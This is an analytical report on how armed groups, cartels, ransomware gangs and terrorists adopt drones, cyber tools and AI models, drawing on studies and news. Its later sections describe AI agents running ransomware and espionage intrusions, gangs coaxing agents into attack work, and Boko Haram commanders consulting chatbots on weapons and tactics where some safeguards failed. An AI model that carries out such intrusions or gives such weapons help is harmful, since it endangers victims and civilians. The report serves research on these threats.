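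A likely reason is that buying a drone is only a small part of adopting the technology. A group at war constantly loses aircraft and has to replace them without exposing its suppliers. Dass describes how Islamic State ran a purchasing network across Europe, the Middle East and Asia, partly through front companies. The group also needed operators, instructors to train replacements for those it lost, and commanders who knew when drones were useful. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham spent more than ten years on research and training before its drone unit played a key part in the capture of Damascus in 2024. An ally that has already built such a system can save a group much of that time.

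Nigeria offers a rough before-and-after comparison. An older U.S. Air Force commentary, *Miniature Menace*, argued that Boko Haram could have benefited greatly from drones but never built the international network it needed to import them. Islamic State's trainers later taught fighters from a faction that had split from Boko Haram and joined Islamic State. Drones also became cheaper and better in the meantime, so the new tie may not explain all of the change.

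Adoption may have explanations other than ties between groups. Rossiter (2018), in *Drone usage by militant groups*, argues that it depends heavily on the setting of the conflict, the group's aims and its capacity to absorb the technology, the last of which comes from adoption-capacity theory. Groups fighting in the same war often have both similar needs and ties to one another, so a study that measures the ties better than the needs could overestimate the effect of the ties.

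### What counts of drone attacks show

The geography of drone attacks makes this problem worse. *Taking Fourth-Generation Warfare to the Skies* (Haugstvedt and Jacobsen, 2020) lists 440 cases of non-state groups using armed drones. *The Militant Drone Playbook* (Doctor and Walsh, 2021) reports that over 98 per cent of these attacks took place in the Middle East, and that Islamic State and the Houthis carried out more than 80 per cent of them. With so few groups responsible, the effect of alliances is hard to separate from the effects of other features common to Middle Eastern wars.

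Haugstvedt's 2024 update, *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, extends the count to 1,122 attacks between 2006 and 2023. Groups with ties to Iran carried out 53.9 per cent of them, including 431 by the Houthis. A count of attacks mainly shows which groups fought the most, so these figures are weaker evidence for the importance of state sponsors than they appear. One sponsored group that launches 400 attacks counts as much as 400 independent groups that launch one each. Chávez and Swed's study is a better guide to who adopts drones because it counts each group once.

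Islamic State is the main evidence that a group does not need a state sponsor. It carried out 257 of the attacks, almost a quarter. *On the Horizon*, an article in CTC Sentinel, describes how Hezbollah and Hamas pioneered the militant use of drones with state support, and how Islamic State then used commercial models on a much larger scale without it. But Islamic State had largely uncontested territory in which to experiment, and a central committee that standardised production. Its case shows that money, land and organisation can replace a sponsor, but few groups have had as much of all three.

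### Cartels and skills from war zones

Individuals also spread skills, and Mexico is the most discussed case. According to the think-tank analysis *Illicit Innovation* (CSIS, 2025), Mexico's defence ministry counted five drone attacks by organised crime in 2020, 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. Cámara de Diputados (2023), a document from the lower house of Mexico's Congress, adds 260 for the first part of 2023, for a total of 605. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel has a dedicated unit of drone operators with its own insignia.

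The size of the increase is uncertain because the counts differ so much. Haugstvedt found only 22 attacks in Mexico up to the end of 2023 with verifiable details such as the date, place and target. CBS News (2023) reported that the official figures might be too low, since people in parts of the state of Michoacán described almost daily attacks. DroneXL (2026) summarises a report based on data from ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence. The report attributes 42 attacks between 2021 and 2025, about 19 per cent of the incidents, to the Jalisco cartel and 136 to unidentified groups. Those figures imply a total of roughly 220 attacks over five years, about a third of what the ministry counted in a shorter time. Of the attacks whose perpetrators are known, the Jalisco cartel would then have carried out about half.

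Some observers connect the cartels' use of drones with the war in Ukraine. Kempkey and colleagues cite reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to get drone training, but they note that the rise in attacks came first. Attacks jumped from five to 107 in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion. The war therefore can't explain why the cartels started using drones, though it may be helping them use drones more effectively.

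More recent reports describe the cartels recruiting Colombian veterans of the war in Ukraine who have experience with drones. Ocaño (2026), in *Cárteles reclutan a colombianos excombatientes en Ucrania expertos en drones*, relays a Washington Post investigation into this recruitment. Unomásuno's *Cárteles mexicanos entrenan drones con veteranos colombianos de la guerra en Ucrania* (2026) adds that the Post relied on a US official and other people with direct knowledge, and that the cartels use both large payments and coercion. Some builders of drug-smuggling submarines also used coercion, kidnapping naval engineers.

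A cartel that hires a veteran gains the same kind of tacit knowledge as a group that hosts an ally's trainer, but a database of ties between organisations would not record the hire. Some groups that appear isolated in studies of alliances may therefore have had plenty of outside help.

Kempkey and colleagues think skills from war zones are unlikely to increase the number of attempts at catastrophic terrorism but likely to make attempts more successful. They add that human skill has spread so far, rather than knowledge of AI. Their assessment is a structured judgement, not an estimate from data, but it fits the evidence that succeeding takes much more capacity than trying.

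### Why sponsors both equip and restrain

A state that arms a militant group can hurt an enemy without sending its own soldiers, but the enemy may hold it responsible for whatever the group does. Ackerman and colleagues use this risk to explain their finding that, among groups pursuing chemical weapons, those with a state sponsor were about 45 percentage points less likely to use or try to use one. They give the American attack on Afghanistan after 11 September 2001 as an example of what a state might fear.

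In earlier research, two members of the team found a similar pattern in conventional violence. More than half of the organisations in their database had never killed anyone. Groups with state sponsors were more likely than others to have killed, but less likely to kill in large numbers. Sponsors seem to make their clients more capable while discouraging attacks that could start a war between states. The political scientist Daniel Byman has similarly described Syria as trying to foster, exploit and limit its clients at once.

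State sponsorship had no clear effect on whether groups started to pursue chemical weapons. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that a state has little control over a group's early plots, which can begin without the state's knowledge, but more influence over what the group does with a finished weapon.

The 45-point figure is not reliable. It comes from 59 organisation-years, of which only 15 involved use or attempted use, and the model estimated the effects of 12 factors at once. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per factor, and this model had just over one. States may also choose disciplined clients, in which case the restraint would have existed without sponsorship. When Ackerman and colleagues analysed all the organisations together, sponsorship had no clear effect on use.

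The same reasoning about risk can explain why Iranian sponsorship makes drone adoption more likely. Supplying armed drones breaks no taboo comparable to the one on poison gas, and retaliation may fall on the client rather than the sponsor. After militants attacked American targets in Iraq and Syria with drones in 2021, the United States launched airstrikes against the groups responsible. The risk to a sponsor can still become serious. Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* attributes the January 2024 drone attack in Jordan, which killed three American service members, to Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia that Iran supports.

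Iran's clients have shown little restraint in using drones. Doctor and Walsh report that 62 of the 115 drone attacks the Houthis carried out between April 2018 and October 2019 were against civilian airports or critical infrastructure, and only 27 were against military bases or troops. Iran may have wanted such attacks or been unable to prevent them. A sponsor also has little control over what its clients pass on, as the spread of Houthi weapons to al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch shows. Restraint that depends on a sponsor's fear of retaliation will probably weaken each time the technology changes hands.

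### Whether allies cause adoption

The statistical studies show that connected groups adopt more often, but they do not establish that the connections cause adoption. Ambitious groups may look for allies who can help them, or well-connected groups may attract more attention from journalists, police and researchers.

Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula seems to have wanted drones before its Houthi contacts supplied them. Dass says that its leader, Khaled Batarfi, introduced drones in mid-2023 to improve the group's image while it was in decline, and that the Houthis helped it obtain them. Hezbollah's interest in drones also seems to have come from outside its alliance with Iran. *On the Horizon* traces it to Israel's use of drones against the group in the 1990s, after which Iranian technology helped Hezbollah build its own programme. Even if the allies didn't prompt the groups' interest in drones,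 their help was a cause of adoption, because cutting the ties could have stopped or delayed the programmes.

In Ackerman and colleagues' model, each additional rival raised the probability of chemical use by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for each additional ally. Rivals do not send trainers, so this result suggests that alliances may not matter only because allies share skills. Ackerman and colleagues attribute the effect of rivals to outbidding, in which groups that compete for the same supporters try to outdo one another. The same pattern could also appear if prominent groups had both more recorded rivals and more recorded plots.

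Uneven attention from researchers could make alliances appear to double the risk that a group pursues a weapon, even if alliances had no effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of 1,000 groups are well documented and half are obscure. In each half, 50 per cent of groups have allies, and 10 per cent of both allied and unallied groups pursue a weapon. Researchers discover 90 per cent of the alliances and 90 per cent of the pursuits among the well-documented groups, but only 10 per cent of each among the obscure ones. They would record pursuit by about 8 per cent of the groups they classed as allied and 4 per cent of the rest. The rule of assuming that there is no tie without clear evidence is sensible, but it makes this error possible.

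Uneven attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. If alliances only made groups more visible, they should predict pursuit much better than use, as host-country wealth does. But in the 2014 models, having 15 allies multiplies an average group's probability of pursuing chemical weapons by about five, and its probability of using them by roughly five to ten.

Better data on timing would help separate the remaining explanations. If allies cause adoption, ties should usually form before a group shows any interest in the technology, whereas an ambitious group would show interest first and then look for partners. Ackerman and colleagues found some evidence that groups with more alliances begin pursuing chemical or biological weapons sooner. This fits both explanations, because an ambitious group could gather allies early and start a weapons project soon afterwards.

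Data on what each ally could offer would help even more. A tie to a group that already operates drones should predict adoption much better than a tie to one that has never flown any. If both kinds of tie predicted adoption equally well, shared skills would be a poor explanation. Chávez and Swed have begun work of this kind. Their project page, *Violent Non-State Actors Usage of Drone Technology* (Swed 2019), lists a conference paper on how drones spread through social networks and a 2026 dataset on innovation and adoption by armed groups.

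The most convincing evidence would come from ties that form or break for reasons unrelated to the technology. For instance, a government might destroy a group that uses drones, or a peace agreement might end that group's support for others. Researchers could then compare its former partners with similar groups that had kept their allies. If only the former partners' drone programmes shrank or plans stalled, neither ambition nor press coverage would easily explain the difference.

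## Cyber tools and the pull of profit

A group with no ally to train it can sometimes buy help from strangers. This is unusually easy with cyber tools because criminals already run large markets in them, so a group with money can do more than its own members could alone. Even so, the tools have spread very unevenly. Criminals use them every day and political activists use them often, while terrorist organisations have talked about destructive cyberattacks for years and achieved little.

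### Gangs, activists, fronts and terrorists

Criminal gangs break into networks for money, either by stealing data to sell or by using ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Hacktivists, who are politically motivated hackers, want to embarrass or disrupt an opponent. State-linked fronts look like independent groups but serve a government. Terrorist organisations would use cyber tools, as they use bombs, to frighten people beyond the immediate victims.

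Hacktivists often rely on distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with so much traffic that other users can't reach it. These attacks depend more on the number of participants than on their skill. *Societal Cost DDoS Attacks* (Alvarez, 2025) describes NoName057, a collective responsible for thousands of DDoS attacks on Ukraine and its allies, including on electricity suppliers and public transport. Authorities warned about 1,100 of the group's supporters and 17 administrators that they could face prosecution. Six of the seven suspects named in international arrest warrants lived in Russia, which suggests that the Russian state tolerated the group, but not necessarily that it gave the orders.

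Hackers who pose as another group can badly distort the record of who uses cyber tools. In April 2015, hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French television network TV5Monde off the air and posted Islamic State propaganda on its accounts. French investigators later linked the attack to Russian hackers. If a database listed the attack under Islamic State, it would overstate the group's abilities, because the attack was far more impressive than any cyberattack the group is known to have carried out.

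### Where profit-seeking offenders live

Technical data are a poor guide to where cybercriminals live, because someone in Romania can use hijacked computers in the United States to attack people in a third country. *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024) therefore relies on a survey of cybercrime investigators and intelligence specialists. Of the 245 invited, 92 completed it in 2021. For each of five types of profit-driven cybercrime, each expert could name up to five countries as major sources and rate the offenders there from 1 to 10 for impact, professionalism and technical skill.

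A country's score is its average rating times the share of possible nominations it received, times ten, so the maximum is 100. The table lists the seven countries with the highest overall scores and gives their scores for three of the five types.

| Country | Overall | Technical products and services | Attacks and extortion | Scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 58.4 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 21.7 |
| Ukraine | 36.4 | 53.0 | 50.8 | 11.2 |
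| China | 27.9 | 40.2 | 24.2 | 15.8 |
| United States | 25.0 | 27.6 | 17.7 | 22.7 |
| Nigeria | 21.3 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 52.2 |
| Romania | 14.8 | 17.8 | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| North Korea | 10.6 | 8.7 | 25.3 | 2.2 |

Countries specialise in different types of cybercrime. Russian and Ukrainian offenders dominate the technical crimes, including ransomware, while Nigerian offenders mostly run scams. The experts named 97 countries at least once, but the first six in the table ranked in the top ten for every type of crime.

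The scores exaggerate differences in ability. Ghana's offenders have an average rating of about 7.2 out of 10, not far below Russia's 8.8, yet the two countries' overall scores are 3.6 and 58.4. Most of the gap comes from nominations, since Russia received about 66 per cent of its possible nominations and Ghana received 5 per cent. The limit of five countries also favours the best-known hubs, because a country that every expert ranked sixth would score zero. Only three of the experts came from South America and eight from Africa, so hubs there may be missing.

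North Korea's inclusion in the table is odd, because the survey told experts to leave out state actors. Bruce and colleagues acknowledge that state and non-state actors are hard to separate, since some offenders who usually work for profit also work for governments, and corrupt officials protect others.

### Jobs, neighbours and protection

The index shows where offenders are but not why. In an article from the University of Oxford, Jonathan Lusthaus, a sociologist who helped create the index, says he suspects that "very capable individuals are being pulled into cybercrime" in places such as Eastern Europe partly because there aren't enough good legal jobs, though he says rigorous research is lacking. He suggests that companies could hire some of these people.

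Russia's history gives the idea some support. The Moscow Times (2014) quotes Alexander Lyamin of the security company Qrator Labs, who said that the Soviet collapse left many mathematically trained people without work and that the less scrupulous took up hacking. This resembles the argument that blocked careers explain why so many violent Islamists are engineers. But hacking makes money, so a frustrated programmer needs no ideology to take it up.

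But the newspaper added that the situation had changed by 2014, and Russia still came first in the index seven years later. The United States and Britain, where programmers have many legal options, are also in the top ten. So a lack of jobs may help create a hub but not be needed to keep it going.

Local ties could explain why hubs last. Lusthaus and the criminologist Federico Varese studied Râmnicu Vâlcea, a Romanian town known for online fraud. Offenders there often chose to work with people they trusted from the same school or neighbourhood, and newcomers could learn the trade from them (Oxford University Press, 2017). Another article, from the University of Oxford, reports that people described one scam as spreading from neighbour to neighbour "like a disease". These ties pass on skills, as alliances between armed groups do.

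Fraudsters in such places also paid corrupt officials or relied on influential friends for protection. A gang whose victims live abroad and whose local police take bribes has much of the safe space that Islamic State had in Mosul, without having to fight for it. Nobody has measured how much protection matters compared with jobs. Bruce and colleagues suggest using their index to test corruption, education and policing as explanations, but there are so few major hubs that the test would have the same small-sample problem as research on unconventional weapons.

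### Repression and political attacks

Political conditions seem to explain attacks by activists better than money does. *Repression, education, and politically motivated cyberattacks* (Asal, Mauslein and colleagues, 2016) compared countries by how likely they were to suffer political DDoS attacks. The strongest factor, after controlling for wealth and internet access, was the combination of repression and a highly educated population. The paper treats these attacks as closer to nonviolent protest than to violence.

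A natural interpretation is that repression gives people a motive and education gives them the means, so neither has much effect alone. "Breaking taboos", by contrast, found that repression had no effect on whether insurgents pursued unconventional weapons. The findings may differ because almost anyone with a computer can join a cyberattack, so grievance can determine who acts, whereas a weapons project requires much more than a motive.

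However, the study explains which countries are attacked but not who attacks them, and governments launch some of the attacks. *At Home and Abroad* used large-scale measurements of internet traffic to study elections in authoritarian countries. Denial-of-service attacks increased around elections but seemed to be aimed mainly at other countries that hosted news websites from the country holding the vote. Governments have a reason to silence such sites. Lutscher (2026), in *How Cyberattacks Became a Censorship Tool*, reports that DDoS attacks hit at least seven exiled Belarusian media sites in the first seven months of 2026. A count by country would record an attack on a Belarusian site hosted in Germany as an attack on Germany, a democracy. Such a count may therefore understate how many attacks repression causes, but some of them are repression by governments rather than activists' responses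 to it.

### Markets as a substitute for capacity

The criminal market predates ransomware as a mass business. Lusthaus (2024) recounts that in 2001 some 150 leading Russian-speaking cybercriminals met in Odessa, Ukraine, for the launch of CarderPlanet, a website where offenders could make contacts and trade illegal goods and services. On later markets, offenders could buy almost every part of a crime separately. *Crime is boring* points out that they no longer need to build their own network of hijacked computers or send their own spam, because they can pay specialists to do it. Much of the specialists' work is routine maintenance, little different from an ordinary system administrator's.

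Ransomware developers similarly rent their software to other criminals, known as affiliates, for a share of the ransoms. An affiliate can also buy access to a company that someone else has already hacked, and pay others to launder the proceeds. The crime as a whole still requires a great deal of skill, but no single participant needs all of it. A small gang's own membership is therefore a poor guide to what it can do.

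Some gangs bring these specialists under one management. Lusthaus's *How Does the Business of Cybercrime Work?* describes groups with heads, line managers and front-line staff, much like a conventional business. The best evidence comes from Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang. In February 2022, after Conti declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a leaker published tens of thousands of its internal messages. They showed that the gang had salaries, recruiters, and separate teams for writing software, testing it and negotiating with victims. Some recruits apparently did not know at first that they were working for criminals, which is one way an illegal organisation can get around the difficulty of hiring specialists.

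Conti also wrote down how to do the work. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, mention a leaked playbook with tasks such as installing particular programs and running standard commands. An affiliate with such a playbook needs less tacit knowledge than someone starting without one. Gangs can write useful instructions because many companies use the same software and the same tasks recur. A group building a biological weapon has no comparable series of successes on which to base instructions.

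Ransoms fund further attacks and show gangs that their methods work, just as successful voyages did for the builders of drug-smuggling submarines. But the market for cyber tools supplies what customers will pay for, and most want access, stolen data and reliable extortion. A ransomware gang has to let paying victims recover their files, or future victims will stop paying. Someone who wants to wreck a power station will find fewer suitable products, and sellers who fear the attention of counterterrorism agencies may refuse to sell to them.

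### From low adoption to routine use of AI

At the start of 2025, attackers seemed to have made little use of language models. Lukošiūtė and Swanda observed that the FBI had recorded no notable rise in phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another count of phishing fell sharply when a provider of free web addresses shut down, which suggested that attackers had been limited by the supply of cheap addresses rather than by their ability to write good emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected criminals to adopt AI if it cut costs, let them attack more people at once, required little expertise or helped them avoid detection. As late as October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks" to work faster, without gaining new offensive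 abilities.

That period is over. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign in which its model Claude carried out much of the work itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports that this way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. The operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 had very different motives:

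- A Russian-speaking operator, whose methods and targets resembled those of Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a particular interest in military drones.
- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. One of them took data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software provider.
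- A Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations, among them foreign governments. One of the students was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a security company.
- A French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

The hacktivist then built a search engine that let anyone look up people affiliated with the targeted political movement by name. A few years ago, this campaign would probably have required a team, and a lone activist with the same grievance might have managed only a DDoS attack. Anthropic concludes that attackers now differ mainly in intent and no longer in sophistication.

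The first documented ransomware operation run by a language model took place around the start of July 2026. The security company Sysdig named the operator JadePuffer. According to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, the operator wanted money and had no apparent ties to any established gang or state. A person chose the victim, set up the infrastructure and supplied at least one stolen password. The AI agent then ran the operation from the break-in to the ransom note, and in one case it recovered from an error in 31 seconds.

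The attack failed as a way to make money. IT Pro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports that the ransom note gave a Bitcoin address often used online as an example, possibly because of a model error. The victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. An experienced gang would probably have caught both problems. The operator had obtained enough technical skill to destroy a company's database but did not know how to profit from it.

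Other gangs soon used AI in similar ways. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware gave stolen passwords to AI agents and let them move through victims' networks. *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) describes partly automated attacks on schools by 3AM, another ransomware group.

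The harm AI has added is harder to measure. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) cites a count of 894 ransomware victims listed in July 2026, up 22 per cent from June and the highest monthly total of the year to that point. One agent-run attack can't account for that rise, and the count does not separate attacks that used AI from the rest. In October, CBS News published *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, but a "link" to AI could be anything from a translated email to an agent that runs the whole intrusion.

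### Skill, cost and the new attackers

The best data on whether AI replaces skill come from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored each account's risk based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

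Technical skill was a weak guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so skill accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* adds that the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

These figures probably understate how much skill still matters. The sample includes only accounts whose activity was detailed enough to classify, so it may leave out many beginners who tried something, failed and gave up. It may also miss some of the best attackers. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose others to avoid being watched. If both groups are missing, the remaining accounts will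 show a weaker relationship between skill and risk than the whole population would. The scores also measure how worrying an account's activity was, and an attack can be worrying without succeeding.

For criminals, the change in cost may matter more than the change in skill. An attack is financially worthwhile when the chance of payment multiplied by the likely payment exceeds the cost. If an attack on a small firm has a 2 per cent chance of yielding a $50,000 ransom, the expected income is $1,000. A gang that would have to spend $3,000 on skilled labour will leave the firm alone, but if an AI agent can do the work for $100, the gang can profitably attack thousands of such firms. Anthropic likewise argues that AI lowers the cost of attacks but leaves the potential gains largely unchanged, so targets that used to be marginal become worthwhile.

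Some attackers pay even less because they run models using access stolen from other customers. The French-speaking hacktivist did this for a month. Brokers and fraudulent resellers now trade in stolen access, so the illicit market has absorbed AI as it absorbed earlier tools.

### Why terrorist groups have achieved so little

Terrorist organisations could have used the same markets, and they have shown interest. In 2012, a US Senate committee publicised an al-Qaeda video calling for "electronic jihad" against American networks. The results have mostly been defaced websites, hijacked social media accounts and lists of names. In 2015, in one of the more serious cases, a hacker from Kosovo stole the personal details of about 1,300 American soldiers and officials and passed them to Islamic State, which published them as a list of targets. There is no well-documented case of a terrorist group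 killing anyone directly through a cyberattack.

Lack of skill, the most obvious explanation, is convincing for attacks on power grids or factories, where an attacker has to understand the particular installation as well as its computers and cannot simply rent that knowledge. It is much less convincing for ordinary intrusions, because criminals with modest abilities have rented what they needed for years, and an organisation that could run drone workshops and a chemical weapons programme could presumably have done the same.

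Cyberattacks may also work poorly as terrorism. A power cut produces no images comparable to those of a bombing, and the public may take it for an accident. When hackers linked to Russia cut the electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours and nobody is known to have died. If a state's hackers achieved only that, a terrorist leader could reasonably decide to put the effort elsewhere. Stolen lists of names suit terrorists better, because publishing them frightens the people named and may encourage someone else to attack them.

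The simplest explanation is that terrorists have easier ways to kill. An attack with a knife, car or gun takes little preparation, while an intrusion may take months and still fail. The same reasoning keeps most violent groups away from unconventional weapons. It also helps explain why criminals do adopt cyber tools, since a gang in one country has no other easy and familiar way to extort money from thousands of companies in others.

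In *Three Essays on International Cyber Threats*, Mauslein (2014) found, using worldwide data beginning in 1990, that countries were more often targets of cyberattacks as they became richer, but less often targets of what he classed as cyber terrorism. Democracies were also less likely to be targets of cyber terrorism. This is surprising if terrorists see hacking as a way to reach powerful Western enemies from a distance. Better defences may explain why richer countries were less often targets of cyber terrorism, but those defences have not kept out criminals, who have a stronger incentive to keep trying.

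AI makes it possible to tell these explanations apart. If lack of skill was the main obstacle, terrorist intrusions should become more common now that one person can run a campaign that used to need a team. If terrorists avoid hacking because it lacks spectacle or because simpler weapons are available, intrusions should stay rare, and the groups that do use AI for hacking should use it mainly to raise money or identify people to attack. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report involved a terrorist organisation, which is slight evidence against lack of skill as the main obstacle. But the company chose its most notable cases from less than a year of activity on its own models, and terrorists have often taken up technologies well after criminals or states.

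JadePuffer is a reason not to rely too heavily on that absence. The attack failed as extortion because the victim could not have recovered the data, but this would not have mattered to an attacker who only wanted to destroy it. Such an attacker also does not need a ransomware gang's negotiators, money launderers or reputation for honouring deals.

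## Which groups and individuals have used AI models

Terrorist organisations have achieved little by hacking, but they have found other uses for AI. Former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria, say their commanders consulted chatbots, including Anthropic's Claude, about weapons, tactics and failed attacks. The chatbots helped with the kind of fighting the group already did, which is roughly what one would expect if terrorists avoid hacking because they have easier ways to kill.

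Most other documented users are individuals or small cells who asked a chatbot for help with a single plot. Someone who asks a few questions before an attack has used AI but has not adopted it as a regular part of operations.

### How Boko Haram took up AI

The evidence on Boko Haram comes from *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study by Antonia Juelich that the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published in July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. They came from both main factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which later received Islamic State's drone trainers, and its rival, JAS. Such access is rare, and MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) reports that Juelich still needed a lot of time to win people's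 trust after working on the movement for almost a decade.

Outsiders seem to have brought AI into the movement. Former ISWAP members said foreign operatives with links to Islamic State ran repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory attended one session. A former member quoted in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* said the trainers used a projector to show the commanders how a chatbot worked. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* adds that Islamic State supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions, and kept giving advice online. JAS members said they had also received training, but through different jihadist contacts.

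Both factions then set up dedicated AI units of five to 20 people. The units stay behind the front line, where they query the models, turn the answers into advice for commanders, train others, and manage the accounts and subscriptions. HSToday points out that this makes the capability more durable than any one member's knowledge. A faction that loses its best operator still has the equipment, the accounts and several colleagues who know the work.

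Ordinary Boko Haram fighters generally can't use the models. They pass questions up to a commander or the AI unit and get the answers back. In a podcast discussion, *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich explains that only mid-ranking commanders and above have access, and that the movement has similar rules for phones and the internet. It doesn't trust its foot soldiers because it relies heavily on coercion. Restricting access probably hinders Boko Haram less than secrecy hindered Aum Shinrikyo, because fighters without access can still ask someone who has it.

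The movement adopted AI faster than drones. Islamic State's drone trainers arrived more than ten years after such groups could first obtain commercial drones, whereas the AI training began around 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A chatbot needs no smuggled parts and can't be shot down, so a trainer with a laptop can deliver most of what a group needs in one visit.

### What members say they gained

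Boko Haram takes much of its equipment from the Nigerian army. When fighters captured an unfamiliar weapon, they used to ask contacts in Islamic State's network about it and wait for a reply or a visit from a trainer. Former members told Juelich that commanders now ask a chatbot how to maintain and repair such weapons. The movement learned to use AI from its allies and now needs them less for routine technical advice.

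One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, but had learned from AI that 20 were sometimes enough. Units also used the models to review attacks that had gone wrong. Members said their bombs had become more powerful, and some told Juelich that the group had reduced its own casualties. Members also said AI had been crucial in arming drones, after long experiments, internet searches and foreign help had not been enough.

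In the best-known example, ISWAP fighters asked a chatbot how to jump motorcycles over the trenches the army had dug around towns and its own bases. They had seen motorcycles jump in a film. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. A former member said the group could cross the trenches the next time it attacked.

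The motorcycle training suggests that AI did not spare the group trial and error, although *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes one commander as saying, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Instructions did not replace practice, as research on tacit knowledge would predict, and the group succeeded partly because its leaders were willing to lose 18 men. Members also described deaths during experiments with explosives after they had followed a model's instructions, but Juelich could not tell whether the advice was wrong or they had carried it out badly. They complained about false answers and said their main limitation was a shortage of people skilled at using AI.

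The models refused some requests, and companies suspended some accounts, but some safeguards failed.

### How much the testimony establishes

All of this comes from the recollections of 27 people who had left the movement, a small and unrepresentative sample. A former commander may exaggerate how modern his unit was, or credit a chatbot with an idea that came from a colleague. However, members of two hostile factions gave similar accounts, and they described accidents and wrong answers as well as successes. I would be surprised if they had invented the AI units, but I am less confident about the size of the benefits they reported.

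The testimony is also old by the standards of AI. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) says the interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, but most of the former members could speak only about 2023 and 2024, and one about 2025. The models they used were much weaker than today's. AI companies replied that their safeguards had improved since then, a claim the study did not test.

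The study also did not measure uplift, the improvement in what the group could do with AI over what it could do without it. Juelich acknowledges that many other things could explain why a group becomes more effective. After losing 60 men in one attack, commanders had good reason to try smaller units whether or not a chatbot suggested it. ISWAP's use of drones is even harder to attribute to AI, because the group had foreign help with them throughout. ASIS International quotes the report as saying that several parallel improvements "enabled complex operations", such as coordinated drone attacks in several places, that no single improvement would have made possible. According to HSToday's more cautious summary, the study does not claim that AI enabled attacks that could not otherwise have happened. The interviews better support HSToday's summary.

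Boko Haram's aims remained conventional. Some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, and Juelich heard that its leaders had apparently discussed biological weapons, which seemed out of reach. The leaders disagreed more about releasing such a weapon than about acquiring one. This evidence is testimony about discussions, and in START's terms those discussions would be a protoplot at most.

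Even with these limits, the study shows that public evidence can lag far behind actual use. In June 2025 the research network GNET (2025) described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated, and cited a report that ISWAP used it to edit videos and written messages. By then, if the former members are right, Islamic State had been training ISWAP's commanders for about two years. Researchers who study terrorists online can see their propaganda, but not the questions a commander types into an AI model.

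### Other armed groups

Evidence on other organisations is much thinner. DW reports that researchers believe JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali, used AI to help modify drones. According to Juelich's report, as quoted by ASIS International, similar training has "likely reached other affiliates" of Islamic State because the organisation shares technical skills across its branches. This inference is reasonable given how drone skills spread, but nobody has documented the training.

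Supporters of a group often began using AI before the group itself did. DW describes Telegram channels where supporters of Islamic State and of right-wing groups discuss AI and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Some jihadist supporters argued that AI was un-Islamic because companies had trained it on Western voices and faces. Boko Haram's leaders evidently adopted AI before that debate was settled, just as jihadist groups had adopted drones while offering hardly any religious justification.

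Al-Shabaab in Somalia seems to have made less use of AI. The political scientist Tricia Bacon, who had recently returned from Mogadishu, gave several reasons on Byman and colleagues' podcast. American airstrikes have made the group wary of phones and the internet, which it would need to use a chatbot. Its propaganda already works well in four languages. It is also training its members to use drones, with skills some learned from the Houthis in Yemen, and Bacon thinks any organisation would struggle to absorb two new technologies at once. By contrast, Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan uses AI to produce material in more languages because it wants to reach new audiences.

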